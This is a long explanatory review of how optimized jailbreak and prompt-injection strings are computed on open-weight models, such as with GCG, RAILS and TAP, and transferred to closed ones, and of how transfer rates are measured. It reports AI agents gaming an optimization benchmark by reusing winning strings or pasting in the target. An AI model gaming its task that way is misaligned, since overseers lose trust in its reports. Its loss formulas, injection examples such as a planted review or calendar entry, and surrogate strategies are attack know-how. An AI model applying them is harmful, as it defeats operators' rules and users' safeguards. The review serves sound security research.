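# Transfer of optimized attack strings from open-weight to closed language models

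## Models, system prompts and what an outside attacker can see

An optimized attack string is text that an algorithm assembles to make a language model produce output that its developer, or the business using it, forbids. Such strings often read as gibberish. The most direct way to compute one requires the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the best-known commercial models keep private. Other developers publish theirs, so an attacker can compute a string on a published model and then try it on a commercial one. If it works there too, the string has transferred.

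Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which improves a string one token at a time, to compute attack strings on small public models. They then used these strings to get harmful answers from ChatGPT, Bard and, rarely, Claude, without access to the internals of any of them.

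### Tokens, weights and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is then a product with one factor per token:

p(reply | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

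The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside the model that turn an input into those probabilities, and even a small model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs examples through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. The gradient supplies those directions by giving the rate at which the error would change if each weight changed a little. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input instead, which indicates which changes to the text would make a chosen reply more probable. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) pointed out, for an earlier kind of neural network, that evaluating the gradient requires knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters.

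Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Google's Gemma 3, and use them to compute its gradients. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, runs on its provider's machines. Outsiders can only send it text and get text back through the provider's app or programming interface, so they cannot compute its gradients.

### One sequence for everybody's text

An online shop that wants a chat assistant can rent a model from a provider instead of training one, and write a page of standing instructions for it. This page, called the system prompt, might tell the model that it is the shop's assistant, give it the catalogue and returns policy, and tell it never to promise a refund and to pass refund requests to the staff. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, calls a business in the shop's position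 an operator. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the counterpart document for its own models, calls the shop a developer and its instructions a developer message, and uses "system message" for text that OpenAI itself adds. Papers on attacks generally use "system prompt" for both developer messages and system messages.

When a customer asks something, the software around the model gathers the system prompt, the customer's message and perhaps some text that the assistant has looked up, such as an order record or a page of product reviews. The programmer sees these as separate, labelled items. A chat template, which is a formatting rule that comes with each model, then joins them into one text, with markers showing where the system prompt, the user's turn and the other parts begin, and converts that text into tokens for the model. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight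 models and the software to run them, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

The guide also shows that the markers are a matter of convention. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned to continue text of all kinds, on text laid out as conversations. Two chat models trained from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The sequence contains no independent record of who wrote each part. A programmer can write the opening words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, and OpenAI lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never produced.

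A model therefore learns which instructions take priority. In an ordinary computer system, a separate piece of code checks permissions, so a user without the right permission cannot delete a file, however they phrase the command. A language model has no such check inside it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only the markers distinguish system instructions from user requests and retrieved text, and that all of this text goes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another.

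The ranking is public. OpenAI's starts with "root" rules that nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's own system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and default guidelines. Tool outputs and quoted text come last and have no authority. The application assigns the labels, so a customer of the shop can't simply declare their message to be the shop's. But the model learns how to treat each label through instruction-hierarchy training, so it follows the ranking only as far as that training generalizes. OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. A later OpenAI post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), gives some of the reasons. Real use contains more unusual cases than any training process can cover. A model can also learn to give the right outputs in training for reasons its developers didn't intend,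 and then behave differently in new situations.

### Harmful content and house rules

An attack string might defeat either of two quite different things, which are easy to confuse because in both cases the model does something it was not supposed to do.

Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests regardless of the system prompt. In one *Model Spec* example, a system message puts the model into a supposed "safety testing mode" with instructions to ignore all safety policies, and the user then asks for sexual material about a minor. The model should refuse, because no system message can override a root rule. A library assistant should also decline to reproduce a book in full, even if its developer has permitted it, because OpenAI treats respect for creators' rights as a rule of the same rank.

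System-prompt compliance is a model's adherence to the operator's instructions when a user or outside text conflicts with them. OpenAI's examples include a maths tutor that must not give away the solution, a recipe assistant that should avoid sports news, and a car dealer's bot that a user orders to sell a car for $1. Anthropic's example is an airline assistant that must not discuss the current weather. The instruction looks odd out of context, but a new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, and would comply.

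The shop's refund rule belongs with these. Shop staff write "We'll refund you in full" every day, and refusal training doesn't teach a model to avoid ordinary sentences like this, so even a model with flawless refusal training might produce it the first time a customer asks. It is wrong here only because of one line in this shop's system prompt, and another shop may want its assistant to say it.

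So there is little reason to assume that a string which defeats one kind of rule will defeat the other. The developer trains refusals into the weights, using many examples of the relevant kind of request. The model receives the refund rule as text at the moment of use, and no one adjusted the weights for this shop, so training can supply only a general disposition to follow operators. (OpenAI's root rules include the duty to follow all applicable instructions in order of authority, but the particular instructions are still the operator's.) It isn't obvious which kind of rule should be easier to break, since refusals have had more specific training, but the refund rule is stated in plain words a few lines above the customer's message.

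The difference also affects measurement. A reader can usually recognize instructions for building a bomb without knowing anything about the system that produced them, but needs the system prompt to tell whether a promised refund means an attack has succeeded. This may partly explain why most published transfer rates concern refusals and only a few concern obedience to operators.

### Direct and indirect injection

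Attacks on refusal training are usually called jailbreaking, and the attacker is typically the user, who wants the forbidden content. Prompt injection is text that tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Hofer and colleagues note that people often conflate the two, though the attacker's aim differs.

An injection is direct if the user types it. A customer who sends the shop's assistant text designed to make it drop its refund rule is attempting a direct injection, which is not a jailbreak by this definition. An injection is indirect if the text is in material that the model reads as part of its work. For example, the assistant might consult product reviews before answering, and an attacker might post a review containing an instruction to promise everyone a refund. When a customer later asks about a kettle, the assistant may read that instruction even though the attacker is not part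 of the conversation.

Indirect injection is more serious when the model is an agent, which can use tools as well as write replies. In one test case that Hofer and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The agent opens the calendar. The event's entry contains planted text, and the agent sends an email to an address the attacker chose.

Under Anthropic's guidelines, models should treat instructions inside documents, emails and search results as information, not commands. Under OpenAI's, such text has no authority unless someone with higher authority delegates some to it. That exception is awkward because people delegate all the time. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki that an intruder has altered, so the user has delegated authority to the altered page. OpenAI wants the assistant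 to notice that switching off two-factor authentication is a strange thing for an IT department to request, and to check before doing anything. This requires the assistant to judge the content of the instructions as well as who has authority to give them.

### What the outsider has to work with

Security researchers sort attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights, and therefore the gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the answers. Black-box access also varies in how much the answers reveal. Papernot and colleagues let their attacker see only the label an image classifier gave each picture, not the probabilities behind it. They reasoned that labels contain less information and that real attackers more often get only labels.

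An attacker who lacks access to a model's weights may still know how the product around it works, and some published experiments assume this. Hofer and colleagues assume the attacker knows the agent's full design, including its prompt templates and tool descriptions, even when the model is closed. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This assumption suits a defender who wants a cautious estimate, but the resulting success rate can overstate what someone with only the product's chat window would achieve.

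An outside attacker lacks the weights and so can't compute gradients of the target model. Often they can't see the system prompt either. OpenAI notes that users may not know that developer or system messages exist, and Anthropic has its models assume by default that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions. According to Lawfare, Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own apps, while other laboratories keep theirs private. A business that deploys a model decides whether to publish its own prompt. Even paying for direct access to the model doesn't reveal everything, since OpenAI may insert system messages that its developer customers don't see. Some models also reason in hidden text before they answer, and the attacker sees at most a summary of it.

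OpenAI stresses that its specification describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A shop might add its own filter that scans replies for the word "refund". It can be hard to tell from the chat window whether an attempt failed because the model followed its instructions or because a filter blocked it, and the two failures require different next steps.

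An outside attacker can type a prompt into the closed model's chat window, read the reply and try again. They can also download an open-weight model and do whatever they like with it in private.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Attacks that transfer from one model to another predate chatbots. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely visible change to a picture, computed to make one neural network mislabel it, often fooled another network trained on different pictures. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this to attack commercial services. They sent 800 queries to a classifier hosted by Amazon and another hosted by Google, trained a substitute on the answers, and computed altered images on the substitute. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of them and Google's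 88.94%. Transfer was already uneven in their tests on handwritten digits, where a decision tree misread between 47% and 89% of the altered images and a neural network between 1% and 38%, depending on the kind of model the images were computed on.

Language models may not behave the same way, for two reasons. First, the substitutes in that work were trained on the target's own answers to imitate it, whereas an attacker who downloads a chat model is using something that another company built for its own purposes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the image research, observes that an attacker whose model has not learned from the target relies partly on luck. Second, the image attacks only had to make the classifier wrong, whereas the customer who wants a refund needs the model to produce a particular sentence. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense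 Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a 2017 finding by Liu and colleagues that images meant to cause any error transfer easily, while images designed to produce one particular wrong label rarely produce that label on a different model.

An attacker can compute gradients on an open-weight model and work on it for as long as they like, but they can reach the shop's assistant only through a text box. How much of what they learn on the open model is useful against the closed one?

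## How an attack string is optimized on an open-weight model

To find a string that makes a chat model answer a request it normally refuses, an algorithm needs a score it can compute for any candidate string, so that it can tell which of two is better. It can't search directly for "an answer the developer would forbid", so the score is usually the probability that the model's reply will begin with a particular phrase, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. An attacker who has the weights can compute this probability exactly, without generating a reply.

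Zou and colleagues express this as a loss, a quantity that the algorithm tries to make as small as possible:

loss(string) = −log p(target opening | system prompt, request, string)

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the opening's probability, so it is 0 if the opening is certain, 2.30 if the probability is 10%, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term for each token of the opening. The algorithm changes only the string, while the weights, the system prompt and the request stay fixed.

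Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not maximizing the probability of a complete forbidden answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may be much less likely than others that would serve just as well. A full answer also ties the string to a single request. In addition, the attacker would need to have the answer already. The target opening repeats the request because a target can also be too short. If the target is only the word "Sure", a string equivalent to "never mind, tell me a joke" does very well, but the model then tells a joke instead of answering the request.

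### Why an opening can stand in for an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a model which has written "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" will often go on to explain how, because refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

In one study, researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. That rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn this from ordinary text. The effect also works in reverse: when the researchers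 started a refusal-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

They also suggest how training leads to this. People who write example replies don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off. Later in training, the developer scores the model's own replies, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a bad beginning to correct.

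How well the affirmative opening works as a stand-in therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, and it often resisted common attacks better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent before it commits to a decision. That training affects the whole assessment, and its effect peaks near the decision instead of at the first few tokens. An affirmative opening would be a poor target against such a model, though an attacker with the weights could presumably target the decision itself.

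Attack strings can be optimized to break house rules as well as to overcome refusals. For the online shop's refund rule, the attacker only needs the model to say "We'll refund you in full", so that sentence can be the target. Zou and colleagues ran a comparable test with 100 fixed harmful sentences, drawn from a set whose average length was 16 tokens. Their method made the open-weight model Vicuna-7B produce the exact sentence in 88% of cases and Llama-2-7B-Chat in 57%. Other house rules can be broken by many different sentences. An airline assistant told not to discuss the weather could do so in countless ways, so the attacker has to choose an opening as the target and hope that the rest follows.

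### When the opening misleads

The simplest failure is a reply that begins as intended and then refuses. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) prints a reply from Llama 2 that starts "Sure, I can't satisfy your request". A less obvious failure is a reply that begins with the target phrase and continues with something vague and useless. This is the main objection to optimization attacks in *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the loss can't distinguish a cautious hedge from a usable harmful answer because it is computed from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Its method has the model write a reply and uses a second, small model to score how harmful that reply is. The paper reports success on up to 89% of harmful requests against open-weight models, but the method requires a written reply for every candidate.

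An optimizer can also minimize a badly chosen loss without producing a successful attack. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an attempt to minimize the probability of a list of standard refusal phrases. Llama 2 models ended up refusing in Shakespearean English, which contained none of the listed phrases, so the loss was low even though the attack had failed.

The standard phrase also suits some models better than others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) measured the loss of a "Sure, here's" opening on a harmless request for a blog post about a software library. The loss varied across models and was extremely high for several with extra safety training. A high loss on a harmful request may therefore partly reflect that the model rarely begins replies that way. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that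 strings optimized for an affirmative opening led models to recite the phrase word for word, while a different objective produced harmful replies closer to the model's usual style.

The choice of target opening can have a very large effect on measured success. *AdvPrefix* (2024) kept the optimizer and changed only how the target opening was chosen. Judged success rose from 14.1% to 79.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only from 47.0% to 58.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. So when an attack with the standard phrase fails, the model may be robust, or the phrase may have been a bad target for it.

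Researchers have used a similar shortcut to count successes, treating any reply without a stock refusal phrase as one. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this check with having GPT-4o judge the reply's meaning. The success rate on one small Qwen model was 93.3% by the phrase check and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgment. On a small Llama model, it was 68.7% and 39.9%.

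### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

After defining a loss, the attacker needs to find strings that make it small. This is fairly easy with images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but tokens have no in-between values. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a ten-token string has about 320,000 possible single-token swaps, and running the model on all of them at every step would be far too slow.

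GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps. It represents each position in the string as a list of numbers, one per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the current token and 0s everywhere else. The gradient gives how fast the loss would change if each number rose slightly, so GCG can estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position in a single calculation.

These estimates are rough because a gradient is only reliable for small changes, while a real swap changes one slot from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. GCG therefore uses the ranking only to choose candidates. It randomly samples from the promising swaps, runs the model on each resulting string to get the true loss, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process hundreds of times.

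Here is a toy version with invented tokens. The current string is *blim tor vask*, and the target opening has two tokens. The surrogate gives the first a probability of 20%, and gives the second 50% once the first is in place. The opening as a whole has a probability of 10%, and the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. The algorithm tests three swaps from the shortlist:

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True probability of the opening | True loss |
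|---|---|---|---|
| *tor* → *quen* | 1.2 | 8% | 2.53 |
| *vask* → *plo* | 1.5 | 20% | 1.61 |
| *blim* → *dax* | 1.9 | 12% | 2.12 |

The swap with the best estimate raises the loss. The second swap doubles the first token's probability to 40% and leaves the second token's unchanged, so the opening's probability rises from 10% to 20% and the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. The new string is *blim tor plo*. Doubling the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69, whether it goes from 10% to 20% or from 0.001% to 0.002%, so the algorithm can detect progress long before the opening is likely. But a falling loss doesn't mean that the attack works yet. At 20%, the model will still usually begin its reply some other way.

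The optimized strings look like gibberish because nothing in this procedure rewards them for making sense. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, used gradients to shortlist swaps before GCG did, but it chose one position in advance and tried only swaps there. In Zou and colleagues' test with fixed harmful sentences on Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%, though they describe the difference between the methods as seemingly minor.

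The search sometimes has little success, even with full access to the weights. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues, only 4.0% of GCG's attempts succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Tan and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's size. But they tested only three models, each from a different developer, and used fairly little computation, so it's hard to separate the effect of size from the other differences between the models.

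### Many requests and several surrogates

A string optimized for one request may be useless for the next. To get a universal string, one that works for many requests on the same model, the attacker adds up the losses:

universal loss(string) = Σ over requests [ −log p(opening for that request | request, string) ]

Every term uses the same string, but each request has its own opening. A string that works very well on one request and badly on the rest has a high total, so the search tends to select strings that work on many requests. Such a string may also work on requests that were not in the sum. Zou and colleagues optimized one string over 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

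An attacker who plants a product review for a shop's AI assistant to read would need a universal string, one that works whatever the question is, because they can't know what the next customer will ask.

A second sum runs over models:

total loss(string) = Σ over surrogates Σ over requests [ −log p(opening | request, string), computed on that surrogate ]

Optimizing a string on several models at once is meant to improve transfer. A string optimized on a single model may exploit a peculiarity of that model. One that has to work on several models can rely less on the peculiarities of any one, so it has a better chance of working on a model the attacker can't inspect. This isn't guaranteed, because the summed loss doesn't include the closed target. When Zou and colleagues added more surrogate models, success rose on some closed models and fell on GPT-4.

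The sum over requests and the sum over models are easy to confuse because the same algorithm handles both, but a string that works for every request on one model can fail for all of them on every other model.

GCG also restricts which surrogates can go into the sum. Its gradient has one entry per vocabulary token, so adding the gradients of two models is only straightforward if they share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Zou and colleagues used versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, which are both built on Meta's LLaMA. Because these models are so closely related, optimizing a string against all of them is weaker evidence that it generalizes than the number of models suggests.

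### Searching without gradients

The attack uses the gradient only to propose swaps and chooses among them by their true loss, so it could instead propose swaps at random. Nurlanov and colleagues published a method that does this, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), in January 2026. At each step, it makes many copies of the current string, replaces tokens at random, computes the loss of each copy and continues from the best one.

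In their test on Llama 2 7B, with equal computation and one attempt per request, this bare search succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of harmful requests and GCG on 45% (±5), so using the gradient made no clear difference. The full RAILS method reached 80%, mostly because of the steps it adds after the search. RAILS records every string it has tried, selects a varied set that includes some without the lowest loss, has the surrogate answer each one, and uses a classifier to identify which answers are actually harmful. This directly addresses the problem that a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. It also makes the comparison with GCG uneven, because GCG had to submit its single lowest-loss string unchecked, and an attacker could add the same check to GCG.

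RAILS still requires the surrogate's probabilities for the target tokens, which a chat window doesn't show. An attacker who has downloaded the surrogate can compute both these probabilities and gradients, so the advantage of RAILS for them is a wider choice of surrogates. RAILS treats each candidate as ordinary text, has each model tokenize it with its own tokenizer, and adds the losses. Nurlanov and colleagues could therefore optimize one string on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together, even though only 11% of Qwen's vocabulary also appears in Llama 2's.

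### Attacks that a language model writes

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced, uses neither a target opening nor the model's probabilities. One language model, the attacker model, writes prompts in ordinary prose, and another, the evaluator, grades them. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of the current prompt, with the earlier attempts and their results in view.
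2. The evaluator discards variations that look unlikely to get the forbidden content.
3. The software sends the remaining ones to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. If one of them succeeds, the search ends.
4. Otherwise the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round and the rest are dropped.

An earlier method called PAIR uses a single chain of such revisions, without branching or discarding. Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect of each addition. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, while a version that wrote only one variation per round succeeded on 48%. A version that discarded nothing did almost as well as the full method but sent nearly twice as many queries to the target. Discarding therefore mainly saves queries, which matters to an attacker who pays for each one or fears being noticed.

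These results come from direct attacks, in which TAP used the closed model's replies to revise its prompts, so they don't measure transfer. But an attacker can also run TAP privately against an open-weight model and then try the finished prompt on other models. Because the evaluator judges whole replies, TAP avoids the problem of replies that start to comply and then refuse. However, it is limited by how well the evaluator judges replies and how good the attacker model's prompts are. Nurlanov and colleagues argue that methods of this kind often miss the precise token combinations that break well-defended models.

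GCG and RAILS produce unreadable strings of tokens, while TAP produces readable prose. A filter can catch unreadable strings by measuring how improbable a text is as ordinary language, which is one reason Mehrotra and colleagues consider readable attacks the greater threat. But when Nurlanov and colleagues set such a filter strictly enough to block 5% of genuine user messages, RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG.

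The two kinds may also transfer differently. Noise may depend on how a particular model splits and weighs odd fragments of text, whereas a persuasive story means much the same to any model trained on English. The evidence for this from chat models is thin. Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP's prompts transferred to other models at about the same rate as those of the methods they compared it with. Nurlanov and colleagues report higher transfer for RAILS's noise than for TAP's prose, but the TAP prompts came from GPT-4 Turbo and the RAILS strings from small open-weight models, so the difference could be due to the source models rather than the kind of text. Hofer and colleagues have since run GCG and TAP against tool-using agents.

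### Optimizers designed by an AI agent

Researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG. In March 2026, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues reported in *Claudini* that an AI agent could produce better ones. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent on a computing cluster, the code and results of existing methods and told it to keep inventing new ones. In each cycle, the agent read the results so far, wrote a new optimizer to search for attack strings, ran it and checked the loss.

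For the main comparison, the researchers removed everything specific to jailbreaking. The target was ten random tokens, and the loss was the target's negative log-probability. They compared the agent's methods with 33 earlier ones under the same limits on computation and string length, and used a conventional tuning program to find better settings for 25 of the earlier methods. Over five open-weight models, two of which the agent had not used during development, its best methods reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method and 4.43 for GCG with its original settings. On Llama-2-7B, however, tuned GCG reached a lower loss than either of the agent's two best methods.

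RAILS came near the bottom of this ranking, with an average loss of 13.01, even though it nearly tied with GCG on Llama 2. The different targets may explain this. Chat models often write "Sure, here is", so random swaps may be enough to elicit it, but no model would write ten random tokens unprompted, and eliciting those may require guidance from the gradient. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method that ranks low on random targets is not necessarily a weak attack.

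They also ran the new optimizers on a more realistic task. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open-weight model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The goal was to make it print one fixed word instead of doing what the user had asked, which is much closer to the refund case than to a harmful request. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned earlier method on 82%. (The first version of the paper gave 56% for the best earlier method, so the size of the lead is less certain than the lead itself.)

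The paper describes this as transfer, which could mislead readers because only the algorithm carried over from the small models to Meta-SecAlign. The researchers used it to compute new strings on Meta-SecAlign itself, with full access to its gradients. They state that the new methods work only in the white-box setting, and the experiment doesn't test whether a string computed on one model works on another.

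The researchers also found no fundamentally new idea in the agent's methods, most of which recombine published tricks and adjust their settings. In a separate run against an OpenAI safety filter, the agent eventually ran out of improvements and began to cheat, for instance by starting each search from the previous winning string. This lowered the reported loss but didn't help on new cases. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5 in the same role, it exploited the fact that the string was longer than the random target by pasting the target into the starting string.

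Better optimizers make it easier for an attacker to find strings that break a surrogate model, but don't necessarily make those strings more likely to break other models. In one run that Zou and colleagues tracked, success on closed models rose during the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates never went back up.

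## What counts as transfer and how its rate is measured

A string transfers from surrogate A to target B if an attacker optimized it on A and it then works on B unchanged. If the attacker edits the string in response to B's replies, the attack on B is at least partly direct. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack method as a procedure that takes a model, a set of requests and a judge (the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success) and produces altered prompts. It calls the attack direct if the researchers test those prompts on the same model, and a transfer attack if they test them on a different one.

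The rate is a fraction:

transfer rate (A → B) = successful attempts on B ÷ all attempts on B, for strings optimized on A

Researchers disagree about what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success, and their choices can change the measured transfer rate severalfold.

### Universality and rediscovery

Researchers measure transfer by testing the same string on different models, and universality by testing it on different requests to the same model.

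Transfer to new models is easy to confuse with transfer to new requests because papers use similar terms for both. The title of Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) refers to universality across models. Strings that broke one model usually also worked on new requests to that model, even on new subjects such as hate speech, but they did not reliably break other models. Chouldechova and colleagues also use "transfer" for tests on requests that were not used in the optimization, even if the model stays the same. A reader therefore has to check whether the model, the requests or both changed between the optimization and the test.

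Rediscovery can also look like transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for 13 models. When the organizers grouped the successful attacks by similarity, the largest group contained 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one participant, that had worked on nine models. Another group of 19 texts came from nine participants, who may have known the same trick beforehand. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which the organizers warn may inflate the apparent transfer. Establishing transfer requires running the exact text that worked on one model on another. Rediscovering a trick takes an attacker many attempts against the second model, while a string that transfers may need only one.

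### One experiment, five rates

Suppose researchers optimize 10 strings on an open-weight model, the surrogate, and choose 50 tasks, such as getting a harmful request answered or breaking an operator's rule. Of the 500 pairs of string and task, 300 succeed on the surrogate. Only 15 succeed on the closed target, including 12 that also succeed on the surrogate. The 15 successes cover 11 different tasks, and the best string succeeds on 4 of them. One task succeeds on the target without any string.

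| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 ÷ 500 | 3% |
| Pairs that had worked on the surrogate | 12 ÷ 300 | 4% |
| Tasks on which the best string succeeds | 4 ÷ 50 | 8% |
| Tasks on which at least one string succeeds | 11 ÷ 50 | 22% |
| Tasks that succeed without a string | 1 ÷ 50 | 2% |

All five figures are valid, but they apply to attackers in different situations. An attacker who picks a string and a task at random and tries once has a 3% chance of success. Testing pairs on the surrogate first, and sending only those that work there, raises this to 4%. The 22% figure applies to an attacker who can send all ten strings for every task without getting blocked.

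The 8% for the best string is harder to interpret. A rate for a single string suits the attacker who plants a product review, but the researchers know which string is best only because they tried all ten on the target. An attacker without those results should expect a rate closer to the 3% average.

The 8% and the 22% differ only in the order of two operations:

best string = the maximum, over strings, of the share of tasks on which that string succeeds

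any string = the share of tasks on which the maximum over strings is a success

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the label "Top-1" is used for two different measures. Chu and colleagues count a request as a success if any of several attacks works on it, whereas Yu and colleagues report the success rate of the single attack with the highest average. The same experiment could therefore give a Top-1 rate of 22% by the first definition and 8% by the second.

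The same attack results can give very different success rates, depending on the denominator. When Hofer and colleagues ran two versions of TAP directly against GPT-5, the versions succeeded in 4.5% and 4.7% of attempts. They scored about 14% and 30% when measured by the share of test cases in which at least one of four runs succeeded. In the competition, attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they elicited 13 of the 37 forbidden behaviours, or 35.1%. Neither result measures transfer, but the denominator affects transfer rates in the same way.

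### Repeated tries and the no-attack baseline

Chat models usually pick each token partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If one try succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues take the number 392 from a comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG. Their method, which only varies the settings for random sampling, drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply.

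Zou and colleagues measured transfer differently on GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. They set GPT-4 to give its most probable reply, but sampled eight replies from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any was harmful. When they also counted a success if any of four attack strings worked, the rate was 66.0% on PaLM-2 and 46.9% on GPT-4. PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances to give a harmful reply to each request and GPT-4 had four, so these rates don't establish that PaLM-2 was more vulnerable.

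Repetition complicates the baseline too. In the 500-pair experiment, the 20-point gap between the 22% and the 2% baseline may overstate the strings' effect, because each task got ten tries with a string and only one without. If the target has a 2% chance of complying with any plain request, ten plain tries per task would succeed on about 18% of tasks, and the strings would add very little. If it always complies with one particular request and never with the other 49, ten plain tries would still give 2%. A single plain try per task can't distinguish these cases.

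Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, avoid the problem by giving plain requests as many tries as the attacks. Their baseline on Vicuna rose from 58% with 5 tries per request to 98% with 80, while on Claude Sonnet 4 it rose only from 5% to 9%. With 15 tries each, GCG strings succeeded on 2 of 100 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and plain requests on 5. A difference of three requests could be chance, but there is no sign that the strings helped. (Meade and colleagues, who report the rate with the string minus the rate without it, would record a zero here because they set negative differences to zero.)

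Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat each request 50 times with no attack added and the randomness set very high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge. The 83% partly reflects the choice of requests. The set of 160 included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model has little reason to refuse. Similarly, one of the collections of unsafe instructions that Meade and colleagues used contains the question "What country is inhabited by Dutch?" When a judge counts answers to such questions as successes, the measured rate rises both with and without an attack string.

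Near-duplicate instructions also distort the rate. Meade and colleagues note that 25 instructions in Zou and colleagues' original set contain the word "bomb", so a string that works on bomb requests is counted as succeeding several times on what is nearly one task. They used a more varied subset of 50 instructions.

### Who decides that an attack worked

The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none, so a vague, useless reply passes. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce also contains the words "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a fully harmful answer that mentions that the act is illegal counts as a refusal. For their main results they instead used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content. They list as a limitation that Llama-Guard doesn't check whether the answer is relevant or useful.

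Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored one attack with two judges. The attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a set of fixed rules, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, when scored by ChatGPT.

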